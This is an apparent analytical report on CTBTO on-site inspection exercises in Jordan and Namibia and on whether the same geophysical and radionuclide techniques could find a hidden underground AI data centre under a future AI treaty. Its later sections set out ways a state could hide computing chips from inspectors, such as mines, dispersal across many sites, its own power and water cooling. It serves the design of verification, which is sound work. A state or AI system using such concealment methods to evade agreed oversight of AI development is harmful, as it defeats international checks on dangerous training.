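In polygon 18, a short dirt road ended at a locked, grated door in a hillside, beside a yard of newly laid stones. The inspectors suspected a tunnel. Polygon 29 was an old quarry where a pipe with protruding wires stuck up from the ground. The nearby buildings had cracks, somebody had recently ploughed the land next to the site, and satellite photographs showed improvements to the access road since September. It is unusual to find all of these clues at a disused quarry, although each has an innocent explanation.

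The inspectors used a geoprobe, a machine carried on a truck, to push holes up to five metres deep at the quarry. They put tubes into the holes, drew soil gas into a balloon overnight and compressed it into a cylinder for the laboratory at their base. The laboratory found xenon-133, xenon-131m (a longer-lived form of xenon) and argon-37. By 2 December the inspectors had made several significant xenon detections. An expert told Mackby that the levels could count as strong evidence of a nuclear explosion.

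Maridia attributed some iodine-131 at the quarry to a spill from a groundwater study and denied that the xenon came from a weapon. The argon alone would not have been conclusive, because the quarry was in limestone, and the calcium in limestone raises the natural background of argon. The xenon was harder to explain, because in the scenario the isotope plant had finished its production run a month earlier. Less than 2 percent of the plant's xenon-133 would have been left, and the gas would have had to collect under one particular quarry.

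In 23 days of field work, the inspectors narrowed the search from 1,000 square kilometres to places the size of a football pitch, more than 100,000 times smaller. They did most of this using visual clues, and soil gas provided the decisive evidence.

### Eighteen seismic stations in the mountains

The aftershock network contributed less. In principle it should have narrowed the search early, and the inspectors made it a priority. But Mackby reports that it had only 18 stations, compared with 30 in Kazakhstan and the 40 or 50 that the CTBTO envisages for a full network.

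Eighteen stations spread evenly over the area would have been about 7.5 kilometres apart. Joswig estimated in 2008 that a mini-array can detect an aftershock of magnitude −2, the size the team hoped to record, from 3 or 4 kilometres away at quiet times. Eighteen arrays could therefore have covered between half and nine-tenths of the area at best, and in most places only one array would have been close enough to detect such an event. The team positioned the network based on the estimated epicentre, which would have improved coverage there and reduced it elsewhere.

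The mountains made this worse. The ground rises from the shore of the Dead Sea, about 420 metres below sea level, to mountains that Mackby puts at 6,083 feet (1,854 metres). That is the height of Jordan's highest peak, which is far to the south, so the actual rise was probably smaller, though still more than a kilometre. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for On-Site Inspection* (Gestermann, Sick and colleagues, 2015), written by seismologists who worked on the network, reports "considerable limitations" from the terrain. The seismologists had not expected these because the rehearsals in Austria and Hungary had been on easier ground.

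Steep ground makes the data harder to analyse as well as the instruments harder to carry. A P wave rising at 45 degrees through rock in which it travels 4,000 metres a second takes about 18 milliseconds to cross 100 metres of level ground, and the analyst works out its direction from delays of that size. If one of the outer seismometers is 30 metres higher than the others, the wave reaches it 5 milliseconds late. Without a correction, the analyst could get the direction wrong by as much as 17 degrees, which would move the estimated source about 800 metres at a distance of 2.7 kilometres. The correction is easy if somebody has recorded each sensor's position and height accurately. Gestermann and colleagues found that reliable records of this kind were crucial for locating events.

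Rodents also chewed through cables almost every day, and some data were lost. The inspectors had to negotiate with landowners before they could install equipment.

During the initial period the network detected four local events. The team identified one as an explosion and at least one as a possible aftershock. No public account gives the dates of the planners' three chemical explosions, but if all three took place during that period, the team had recognised only one by the time of its progress report.

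By Ford and Labak's formula, a real nuclear test of magnitude 4 would have caused between about 15 aftershocks above magnitude −1 (in weak volcanic rock) and about 150 (in granite) during those ten days. Three chemical blasts cannot imitate such a sequence. The exercise therefore showed how hard it is to run an aftershock network in mountains, but not how well such a network can lead inspectors to an explosion. *The Seismic Aftershock Monitoring System (SAMS) for OSI* reports a fairer test of the network's sensitivity, in which the seismologists compared its detection threshold with the region's past earthquakes and with those it recorded during the exercise.

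### What the geophysical surveys added

By the CTBTO's count, the inspectors in Jordan used 15 of the treaty's 17 techniques, all but drilling and resonance seismometry, compared with ten in 2008. The exercise was the first to include gravity mapping and, on a limited scale, active seismic surveys. But the geophysicists could not start until 22 November, after the team had already chosen the two main polygons for other reasons.

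At polygon 18, the inspectors used a gravimeter on the hillside above the locked door to check for a tunnel. They marked out two-metre squares with stakes, tape and orange paint, and measured gravity at each one. The formula for a long tunnel gives a drop in gravity of about 24 microgals for a passage 3 metres wide and 10 metres down in limestone. A careful survey could detect that, although the slope would make the terrain correction difficult. At a depth of 30 metres the signal would be only 8 microgals, close to the usual error. The work is also slow, since a strip 50 metres by 20 would need 250 readings, or more than 40 hours at ten minutes each.

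Mackby does not report whether the gravimeter found a tunnel. Polygon 18 was presumably a decoy, since the radioactive gas was found at the quarry. Even a clear gravity signal would have confirmed only that there was a tunnel behind the door, which the inspectors already had reason to suspect from the door itself.

At the quarry, the team also found geophysical signs "consistent with a recent underground nuclear explosion", according to its leader, Gregor Malich, in CTBTO's *Largest-ever CTBT on-site inspection exercise concludes successfully* (2014). He does not say which instruments recorded them. Nobody had set off a nuclear device there, so the site had no real cavity, rubble chimney or disturbed water table. The signs most likely came from the buried casings and pipes, or were readings that the organisers supplied.

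This was a reasonable test of magnetic mapping, since a real site could contain the same kind of steel and a magnetometer would respond to it in the same way. Ground-penetrating radar and electrical surveys can also find shallow metal. To locate a cavity, however, the CTBTO would need gravity surveys, active seismic surveys and deep electrical measurements, and buried pipes are a poor test of those methods. The cave surveys in Austria in 2022 were a harder test of them, although the crew knew where to look.

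Experts at the exercise told Mackby that some inspectors had overlooked obvious signs, and that the team had taken too long to find the iodine-131 at the quarry and had collected too few samples. A high-resolution camera failed on the first overflight, other faults delayed later flights, and some radiation detectors broke down. The experts thought the CTBTO should have run its equipment more often while it was in storage in Vienna.

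### The broken cap and the closed quarry

About 25 people played Maridia's officials. They used the treaty's rules on access to slow the inspectors down, much as the Arcanians had in 2008.

One dispute began when an inspector at polygon 18 was wiping a pipe above the locked door to collect dust and its cap came off in his hand. He should have asked before touching it. Maridia's senior representative demanded an explanation, threatened to bar the team from the site if it happened again and hinted that the inspector might have to leave the country. The inspector replied that the hinge was already broken. The team kept its access, but the timing was bad because the team wanted to bring in the geoprobes the next day.

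Maridia answered that permission for such heavy machines normally took three weeks. The continuation period lasted only 13 days, so a three-week delay would have amounted to a refusal. Even in a real inspection, it would use up most of the month or so available for the later techniques. The two sides kept talking, and the machines arrived on 26 November after a delay of a few days. When the team asked to visit another location, the Maridians said that local landowners objected and that this too would need permission.

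Maridia cited security risks and declared a restricted-access site at the quarry as soon as it noticed the inspectors' interest. The timing suggested that the inspectors might be close to finding what they were looking for. Malich told his colleagues that Maridia seemed keen to get them out of the area, and he took this as a reason to start using the more intrusive techniques.

The geoprobe still took its samples within polygon 29, but Mackby does not say whether the holes were inside the closed site or beside it. The location affects how to judge the result, because the state makes the final decision on entry. If Maridia had drawn the largest permitted site around the quarry, the edge could have been a kilometre from the supposed explosion, and the inspectors could not have counted on finding gas there.

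### Whether hiding a test is now "hopeless"

When the exercise ended, the CTBTO's head, Lassina Zerbo, said it was "absolutely hopeless to try to hide a nuclear explosion from us". He had made a similar claim on 18 November, when he said that the exercise, together with the detection of North Korea's tests, proved that the CTBTO could detect any type of nuclear explosion. The team had not yet filed its progress report then, and it did not find the xenon that decided the case until two weeks later.

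John Walker, who had led the Arcanians in 2008 and headed the evaluation team in Jordan, gave a more careful preliminary verdict. He said the exercise had been successful "on its own terms" and had clearly improved on 2008 and on the build-up exercises. Peter Sankey, a British scientist who had helped write the scenario, also saw "dramatic progress", but wanted the team to upload and process its data faster. The CTBTO planned workshops near Tel Aviv and in Vienna for the first half of 2015 and intended to turn the full evaluation into an action plan for its member states.

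To the exercise's credit, only the control team, which supervised the scenario, knew the answer. The inspectors had much less time than the treaty would give them, but they still picked the right place out of 29.

But the control team also intervened to keep the inspection within the scenario, so the search was not entirely free. On 15 November, before the inspectors had finished listing their polygons, the CTBTO's director of inspections, Oleg Rozhkov, briefed visitors on a story in which the team narrows its search to four places. The added gases are a bigger limitation. In a real inspection, gas has to rise through fractures to the sampling point, and it may arrive late or not at all. In Jordan, the organisers could make a sample radioactive wherever the inspectors had drilled, so this tested the laboratory but not the choice of sampling points.

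The imaginary explosion was also fairly easy to detect. At magnitude 4, it was well above the network's detection threshold, and it leaked enough xenon for two separate sets of stations to pick up. A state that wanted to hide a test could make it smaller, set it off in a large cavity and seal it better. The disputed event in China in 2020 had a magnitude of about 2.75, and xenon measurements have not established what it was.

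Even the speed of the deployment is uncertain. Mackby writes that the CTBTO sealed and sent off all 150 tonnes within six days, but MacLeod had said at the 2012 workshop that the exercise in Jordan would not include the full launch. The evidence shows that the CTBTO can run a large inspection in difficult terrain, and that inspectors can use visual clues and soil gas to find a test site when there is plenty of both. That would worry a careless violator, but the exercise offers little evidence about whether inspectors could catch a careful one.

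### From Sri Lanka to Namibia

The CTBTO planned to hold its third exercise in Sri Lanka in 2025. In early January the government was still preparing, and the Ministry of Defence's *Sri Lanka to Host Prominent International Nuclear-Test-Ban Exercise* (2025) predicted more than 10 million euros in revenue from the visitors. In February, Sri Lanka told the CTBTO that it could not host the exercise. The CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records the withdrawal without giving a reason.

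Namibia had offered to host an exercise in 2022, so the CTBTO returned to that proposal and concluded that the area and facilities were still suitable. Its member states agreed in May 2025 to open negotiations, and Namibia confirmed in November. CTBTO (2025) announced that the change had delayed the exercise by a year, and that it would run from 10 October to 20 November 2026. Twelve years had passed since the exercise in Jordan, long enough for many of the trained inspectors to have moved on. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO had 140 people on its roster of stand-in inspectors and another 96 in training.

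About 250 people took part in Namibia, with 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). They entered through the port of Walvis Bay and based themselves in the coastal town of Swakopmund. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, reports that by mid-October inspectors had begun searching about 900 square kilometres of the Erongo region for sites that the organisers had planted. The N$150m in the headline is roughly 9 million US dollars.

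The search area stretched from the Khan River and the Khan Mine to the Rössing uranium mine and the Valencia uranium project, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). It includes desert, rocky hills and dry riverbeds. The uranium and the mines make evidence of a nuclear test harder to identify. Natural uranium raises the radiation background, and a few of its atoms split by themselves and produce traces of the same xenon that inspectors look for. Blasting at a working mine sets off seismic signals, and old mines contain tunnels and steel. Distinguishing planted evidence from this background would be a stronger result than finding it at a site without uranium or mines.

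The evidence in Namibia may have been less realistic than in Jordan. Namib Times reports that the organisers used artificial data, with no explosives, radiation or nuclear material. If so, the aftershock network had no staged blasts to record, and the laboratory received no samples with added radioactive gas. The organisers would have had to give the inspectors made-up readings, as they did for some measurements in Kazakhstan.

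### New techniques and borrowed ones

In *On-Site Inspection Integrated Field Exercise in 2026 (IFE26)*, Summers and Bramnik compare what the CTBTO used in the first two exercises with what it expected to have available in Namibia. Some of their entries for Jordan seem to describe plans, since they list 50 aftershock stations where Mackby counted 18. The table combines their comparison with the accounts of each exercise. Except for the area, the Namibian column shows what the CTBTO planned.

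| | Kazakhstan, 2008 | Jordan, 2014 | Namibia, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area searched | 1,000 km² | About 1,000 km² | About 900 km² |
| Equipment | 50 tonnes | 150 tonnes | 150 tonnes |
| Aftershock monitoring | 30 stations | 18 stations | Available, with data sent by radio link |
| Magnetic mapping | Partly used | Used | Available, with hired equipment for flights |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Limited use | Used | Available |
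| Electrical surveys | Partly used | Partly used | Available |
| Gravity mapping | Not used | Used | Available |
| Active seismic surveys | Not used | Partly used | Available, with a hired source |
| Resonance seismometry | Not used | Not used | Recording only |
| Argon-37 | Demonstration only | Measured at the base | Analysis away from the site |
| Drilling | Not used | Not used | On paper only |

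Resonance seismometry was the only geophysical technique on the treaty's list that the CTBTO had never included in a full exercise. The plan for Namibia was to record with the aftershock seismometers, but the team had no means of processing the results. Inspectors therefore could not use the recordings to decide where to go next, and this part of the exercise would test the field procedure rather than the method.

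The radio links for the aftershock network may make a bigger practical difference. The volume of seismic data was a problem in 2008. If the stations send their data to the base automatically, analysts can start sooner and inspectors don't have to drive around the desert to collect recordings. They would also notice a broken cable immediately.

To prepare for Namibia, CTBTO tried other additions in 2025 at Čachtická cave in western Slovakia. One was measuring spontaneous potential, the small natural voltages that arise where water seeps through rock or buried metal corrodes. Inspectors need only electrodes and a sensitive voltmeter, because they do not have to send a current into the ground. A team also used distributed acoustic sensing there, for the first time in an inspection trial, with technical help from China. In this technique, an instrument sends laser pulses down an optical fibre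 and measures the light that scatters back. A passing seismic wave stretches the fibre slightly and changes that light, so a single cable can replace a long line of separate receivers. That would help with active surveys, where laying out hundreds of receivers takes much of the time. CTBTO has not said whether the inspectors used the fibre in Namibia.

Other new equipment was for the earlier stages of the search. Up to four inspectors can now record observations simultaneously during the first overflight, with each note tied to a position on the map. Canada agreed to supply two cameras that detect gamma radiation from every direction and show where it comes from.

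The CTBTO was less well equipped to measure argon-37 for the Namibia exercise than it had been in 2014. In Jordan, a portable laboratory at the base, the only one of its kind in the world, measured the gas, but the CTBTO had relied on member states' support for it. The CTBTO's own replacement was still being designed at the end of 2025, so the plan for Namibia was to analyse the argon elsewhere. Only 13 percent of the argon-37 decays during a week in transit. The delay does more harm to the search, because the team has to wait for the results before deciding where to sample next. An uncooperative state could also cause further delay by disputing whether the samples may leave.

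About 80 diplomats, officials and experts were due to visit at the end of October to watch the inspectors. External evaluators also took part, but by early December 2026, two weeks after the exercise ended, no evaluation was public, and the CTBTO had not announced which of the planted sites the inspectors found. After the Jordan exercise, the CTBTO gave itself a year to turn the evaluators' findings into an action plan.

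## Searching for an underground data centre with the same techniques

Training the most advanced AI systems takes very large numbers of specialised chips, and researchers have proposed international agreements to limit it. A state that wanted to break such an agreement could put its chips underground, out of sight of satellites. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a mine or an excavated cavern a likelier hiding place than the seabed, though they think an ordinary industrial building would be easier still to use.

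Suppose inspectors suspect a state is running a large AI data centre inside a mountain, and they arrive with the instruments the test-ban treaty allows.

### The size of the target

The largest known AI data centre, in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1,037 megawatts of computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A hidden one would probably be smaller. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chips that researchers use as a unit of computing power, would need 150 to 200 megawatts. Newer chips do more computing with the same electricity. Epoch AI counts the 946 megawatts of hardware at Colossus 2 in Memphis as equivalent to 1.1 million H100s, so 200 megawatts of similar hardware would be equivalent to about 235,000.

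A mine on Norway's west coast already has room for a data centre of that size. Data Center Dynamics' *Lefdal Mine quadruples power capacity of underground data center* puts its potential at 200 megawatts, with 120,000 square metres of floor in 75 halls. Only 37 megawatts are in operation and 43 under construction, according to 3i Infrastructure, which agreed in 2026 to buy a majority stake. The floor area is plausible for a large AI site, since Epoch AI puts the main building of the first Colossus at about 70,000 square metres and the eight buildings planned at Abilene, Texas, at 360,000 together.

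Lefdal Mine Data Centers, the operator, describes data halls 12 metres wide and 4 metres high. At that height, 120,000 square metres of floor takes up 480,000 cubic metres, 32 times the volume of the one-kiloton example cavity. A state that dug such halls from scratch would remove about 1.2 million tonnes of rock, or 60,000 lorryloads of 20 tonnes, and the spoil heap might well show up in satellite images. If the state used an old mine instead, most of the digging would already be done.

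### What each technique would offer

The table lists what inspectors could hope to find with each of the treaty's techniques, and what else could produce the same sign.

| Technique | Possible sign of a data centre | Other causes |
|---|---|---|
| Visual observation | Entrances, cables, pipes, vents | Mines, underground stores |
| Infrared imaging | Warm air or water leaving the mountain | Mine ventilation, factories, hot springs |
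| Gamma measurements and radioactive samples | None, unless a reactor supplies the power | Natural radioactivity, isotope plants |
| Passive seismic monitoring | Vibration from fans, pumps and transformers | Mine machinery, power stations |
| Active seismic surveys | Echoes from the halls | Mine workings, caves |
| Gravity mapping | Missing rock | Mine workings, caves, light sediment |
| Electrical conductivity | Dry halls or earthed metal | Caves, ore, wet rock |
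| Magnetic mapping | Steel | Volcanic rock, mine equipment |
| Ground-penetrating radar | Cables and pipes in the top few metres | Ordinary utilities |
| Drilling | A hall at the bottom of the hole | Mine workings, caves |

The seismometers that inspectors use to detect aftershocks could also record a data centre's machinery. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, as Teague and colleagues note. The CTBTO's mini-arrays sample fast enough to record tones of up to 250 hertz. In the Finnish mine at Kylylahti, sharp peaks from people and machines spoiled the search for a resonating cavity. Inspectors looking for a data centre would want to find such peaks, especially if they continued through nights and holidays.

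Locating the source would be harder. A steady hum has no distinct start, so analysts could not measure the delay between P and S waves and would learn only the direction of the source. Even to find the direction, inspectors would have to place the seismometers less than 20 metres apart, instead of the roughly 100 metres used in a mini-array. A 100-hertz P wave in hard rock is about 40 metres long, so at the wider spacing analysts could not tell which wave crests to match. The seismometers would also have to be fairly close to the site, because rock absorbs high frequencies quickly. The state could also mount its machines on dampers, a countermeasure that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) mention in *How to Catch a GPU*.

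The network could do better if the state was still digging. In Kazakhstan in 2008, it located blasts that used only a few kilograms of explosive. However, blasting is normal at a working mine.

Gravity mapping is a more promising way to find the halls themselves. If they lay on three levels beneath an area of 80,000 square metres, with half the rock left in place as pillars, halls at a depth of 200 metres would reduce gravity overhead by about 140 microgals. That is roughly 25 times the reduction from the one-kiloton cavity. As with a cave, no displaced rock offsets the signal. A gravimeter would easily detect the reduction on level ground.

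In a mountain, a gravity survey might not detect the halls, because a small error in the assumed density of the rock can produce a false signal larger than theirs. If the halls were beneath 700 metres of rock, their signal would be only 16 microgals. If the state could close 4 square kilometres around the halls to inspectors, as the test-ban treaty allows, the signal at the boundary would be about 1.5 microgals even for halls 200 metres deep.

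An active seismic survey might give a clearer picture. Lefdal's halls are wider than the tunnels the crew detected at Folkestone. But the S-wave survey in Hungary reached only 250 metres, and the mountain could be much thicker than that. Resonance seismometry would probably fail, because running machinery would drown out a tone that researchers have not clearly recorded even in quiet caves.

Electrical surveys would be hard to interpret. Dry halls resist current, but a data centre also contains a large network of earthed metal, which conducts it. An inspector could not predict which effect would be stronger. The survey would also need more than a kilometre of accessible ground to reach a depth of 200 metres.

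The steel in an underground data centre would be hard to detect from the surface. At 50 kilowatts per rack, which Lefdal's operator offers, 200 megawatts of computers would fill 4,000 steel racks. If each rack were as magnetic as ten steel drums, together they would add about 10 nT to the magnetic field 200 metres above them, no more than the natural noise at Frenchman Flat in Nevada.

The power cable is a better target. At 132 kilovolts, the voltage of Lefdal's transformers, a 200-megawatt supply carries about 875 amperes in each of three conductors. Their magnetic fields largely cancel, but if the conductors are 30 centimetres apart, a field of about 6 nT remains 100 metres away. Unlike the rock's field, it alternates 50 or 60 times a second, so inspectors with a receiving coil tuned to that frequency could follow a buried cable to the point where it enters the mountain. Radar could help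 locate the trench.

A state could avoid the cable by generating its power inside the mountain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that naval ship reactors produce tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. The treaty's radionuclide equipment would be useful only if a reactor in the mountain leaked, since it might then release radioactive xenon.

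Whatever the power source, the heat has to be carried out of the mountain, because nearly all the electricity turns into heat and rock conducts it away far too slowly. Removing 200 megawatts with water that warms by 10 degrees Celsius would take a flow of nearly 5 cubic metres a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool in about nine minutes. Lefdal, for example, draws its cooling from a fjord.

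Infrared cameras might not show such a discharge. Teague and colleagues calculated how much a 200-megawatt underwater data centre would warm the sea surface. Even in their most extreme case, a current of 0.17 metres a second would keep the warming to 0.3 degrees, which is within natural variation. In a calm lake, a 150-megawatt data centre would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 degrees. A pipe from a mountain releases its heat in one place instead of over several hectares, so the water near its mouth would be warmer. Inspectors could find this warm water more easily from a boat with a thermometer than from a helicopter.

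The treaty allows drilling only for radioactive samples. A camera lowered down a borehole could show racks of computers, but a state willing to let inspectors drill into a hall would presumably also let them enter it.

### No first alarm

The International Monitoring System can usually estimate when and where an explosion happened, and a government can use that estimate to draw the inspection area. A data centre produces no such event. Its machinery shakes the ground far too weakly for distant stations to detect, and any blasting during construction would look like mining.

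Without a location to start from, a ground survey would take far too long. A gravity crew measuring a point every 150 metres, at ten minutes a point, would need about 930 eight-hour days to cover 1,000 square kilometres, not counting the time to walk between points. Somebody would also have to choose which 1,000 square kilometres to search before the survey began.

Inspectors would have less need to hurry than after a nuclear test, because argon-37 decays and aftershocks die away, while a data centre produces heat and vibration for as long as it runs. But the operator can switch it off and remove the chips, which are the most important evidence. A state cannot remove the radioactive melt from under a test site in the same way. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so servers holding 100,000 chips would weigh about 1,600 tonnes, or 80 lorryloads.

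Once the servers had gone, inspectors would find only halls, cables and pipes, which prove much less than an explosion cavity. A cavity surrounded by fresh fission products has no innocent explanation, but people dig and reuse mines for many lawful purposes. *Take a look inside Europe’s first underground mine* (Farrant, 2025) describes a data centre under construction in a working mine in the Italian Dolomites, beside stores of apples, wine and cheese. The data centre opened in June 2026, 100 metres underground, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews (Avdeev, 2026). A gravity map could not distinguish its server rooms from the storerooms.

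Even if inspectors proved that a site held a data centre, that would not prove a violation. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that more than 80 percent of data centres' electricity went to work other than AI. AI's share has probably grown since, but inspectors would still have to find out which chips were inside and what they were being used for.

### How researchers propose to find hidden data centres

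Most published proposals for verifying AI agreements start with the chips. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a register of chip locations, six include satellite surveillance, and five include monitoring of electricity use. Only Scher and Thiergart's list includes geophysical sensing. They note that governments already use such methods to detect underground construction, but that these may not distinguish a data centre from anything else underground.

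Scher and Thiergart argue for tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, partly because few factories can make advanced chips. They also expect developers to get better at training one AI system across several sites. A state could then divide 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000, each site drawing about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. If all 100,000 chips would fill Lefdal, each site would need only a twentieth of that floor space. At a depth of 200 metres, a void that small would reduce gravity by about 10 microgals, which is close to the error of a careful survey on gentle ground. Dividing the chips would therefore also make gravity mapping much less useful.

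Chip records can show that chips are missing but not where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's estimate that companies had acquired 20.2 million advanced AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to a particular owner. They think further work could reduce the 4.5 million untraced chips to about a million. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, about ten times the size of the example here. Chips that a state secretly made or bought before an agreement began would be the hardest to trace.

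Satellite images can locate data centres, at least those above ground. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the images reliably reveal data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment. That figure comes from a single study, in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above that size in the sample and none of the four below it. Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Lefdal's transformers are inside the mountain and its cooling comes from the fjord, so a similar site could hide much of this equipment, although diesel generators would still need an exhaust outlet.

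*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes the heat of computing hardware as difficult to mask, but it also lists two ways to evade detection from the air or space: putting a data centre underground and pumping its heat into a large body of water. The calculations for a deep outfall support the view that discharging the heat into water could help hide it.

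Electricity records would help if the site used the public grid and the utility cooperated. A steady load of 200 megawatts is easy to see, but it could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, which run day and night too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite American cryptocurrency sites of up to 500 megawatts. If a state generated its own power for the site, the load would not appear in the utility's records.

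The remaining source of evidence is people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centres as a separate task from checking declared ones. Three of its six main methods are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. It treats satellite images as a less robust supplement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, also relies on whistleblowers to report undeclared clusters and provides for challenge inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds financial intelligence, which might reveal chip rentals or hiring.

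Insiders at a large site would have plenty to report, because AI clusters need frequent repairs. Teague and colleagues note that Meta's training of its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 H100 chips was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. Technicians and spare parts would have to keep arriving, and at Lefdal they would all pass through the site's only entrance, according to Capacity's *Data Centre of the Month*. Insiders might still not talk, especially in a state that punishes leaks severely.

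A ground survey would therefore come late in the search, after an informant, a gap in the chip records or a satellite image had led inspectors to a particular mountain. Koopmanschap and Barten call geophysical sensing "a confirmation tool, not a search tool". They did not analyse the method in detail, but the CTBTO's trials support their view, since the clearest detections were of voids the crews already knew about.

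The survey would be most useful if the state admitted to having a mine but showed inspectors only part of it. Inspectors could compare gravity and seismic measurements with the official plan of the mine, trace the power cable and the cooling water, and ask to see any rooms missing from the plan. If the state opened every room, inspectors could count the chips and would have little need for geophysical measurements.

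## Inspection rights for an AI agreement

No AI agreement in force gives one country the right to inspect another's data centres. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. In November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how this would work. The reported terms of these agreements do not mention inspections.

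No organisation could carry out such inspections either. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses to check on states. Inspectors at a data centre would want a list of its hardware to check against what they see. Krawec rates the feasibility of such lists as low for now because nobody has the authority to demand them.

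### What the proposals would allow

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if companies build it under current conditions, has written a complete draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs of more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations. States would have to declare every chip cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring.

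The draft lets one state demand that another accept a challenge inspection of a suspected undeclared site. The accuser needs "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Once the draft's Executive Council approves, the accused state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials from another party may watch the site and search the people and vehicles leaving it. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors, and no state has to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

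The weak point is that the council must approve inspections. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would decide by consensus. Each could therefore veto any inspection of its own territory, so the clause as written would work mainly against other countries. The test-ban treaty prevents such a veto by denying the accused state a vote. The draft would let both powers keep gathering intelligence on each other, but an intelligence agency cannot enter a data centre to count its chips.

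*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, compares several kinds of agreement instead of drafting one. They assume that developers will be able to spread training across small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so small sites need checking too. They rely mostly on special hardware installed in data centres to verify what the chips are doing. They suggest that states use their own satellites and intelligence to learn about a rival's wider activities, such as its spending on chips and power.

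A proposal published by Uppsala University in June 2026 is closer to the test-ban model. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, draws on a database of 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. It proposes a new organisation with a monitoring network that would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspections would come second, prompted by an anomaly in the data or a state's request, or carried out routinely at the most important sites. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, without any state making an accusation.

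*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance but could still carry them out. A joint secretariat would compare records from the chips with other evidence and ask for access if something looked wrong. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, November 2026) also argues that states can constrain AI development in ways that others can verify and independent auditors can check.

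### The test-ban clauses applied to AI

The table lists the test-ban treaty's main inspection clauses and the exercises that accompanied the treaty, with a short assessment of each one's value for an AI agreement.

| Test-ban provision | Problem it addressed | For an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for a request | Baseless accusations | Useful, but most evidence would be secret |
| One area of up to 1,000 km² | Unlimited searches | Wrong shape, since chips may be at many small sites |
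| Closed list of techniques | Spying with unexpected instruments | Useful if the parties can update it quickly |
| Intrusive techniques later | Unnecessary intrusion | Inspectors must secure the chips first |
| Approved equipment | Hidden functions, disputes on arrival | Needed, but digital devices are harder to check |
| Managed access | Exposure of unrelated secrets | Needed, but closed sites could hide the violation |
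| Deadlines of several days | Evidence that fades | Too slow, since chips and files can go in hours |
| 30 of 51 votes to start | Harassment | Guards against abuse but favours states with allies |
| Exercises before entry into force | Untried methods | Could begin now, with real chips |

The monitoring network can usually supply the time and place needed for an inspection request under the test ban. A request under an AI agreement would more often depend on an informant, an intercepted message or a gap in the chip records. If the accuser had to show its evidence to the council, it might expose the informant, and under MIRI's draft the accused could be a member of that council. The draft offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families, but this helps only those who can leave their country.

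There may also be fewer informants in future. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying limits on research, especially once AI systems can do the research themselves. A covert project would then need chips but hardly any human experts, though it would still need people to repair the servers.

An AI agreement would also revive the argument over national intelligence that nearly broke the test-ban talks. MIRI's draft uses the test-ban treaty's compromise wording about international law, but it defines states' own monitoring to include "cyber" methods. If an American agency hacked a Chinese operator's network and found a secret training run, China could object that the evidence was illegal. When China signed the test-ban treaty in 1996, it declared that it opposed using espionage in verification. Negotiators should settle in the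 text whether such evidence is allowed, before any state makes an accusation.

The draft also bans deliberate concealment that impedes such monitoring. A state with an undeclared data centre in a mountain might say it chose the site for cheap cooling and physical security, as commercial operators do. A duty to declare all large underground computing sites would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would not have to prove why the state built there. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found bans on concealment, and on interfering with other states' monitoring, only in bilateral treaties. They overlook the test-ban treaty, which is not yet in force but forbids such interference in Article IV.

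For AI, the number of inspection areas matters more than their size. If a state divided 100,000 chips among 20 sites in different provinces, no single area 50 kilometres across would contain them all. The test-ban treaty does not require a state to accept simultaneous inspections. Under the same rule, a state could move chips from a site awaiting inspection to one that inspectors had just cleared. MIRI's draft does not limit the inspection area or rule out simultaneous inspections, but checking those 20 sites would use up the whole year's quota.

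### Techniques and equipment

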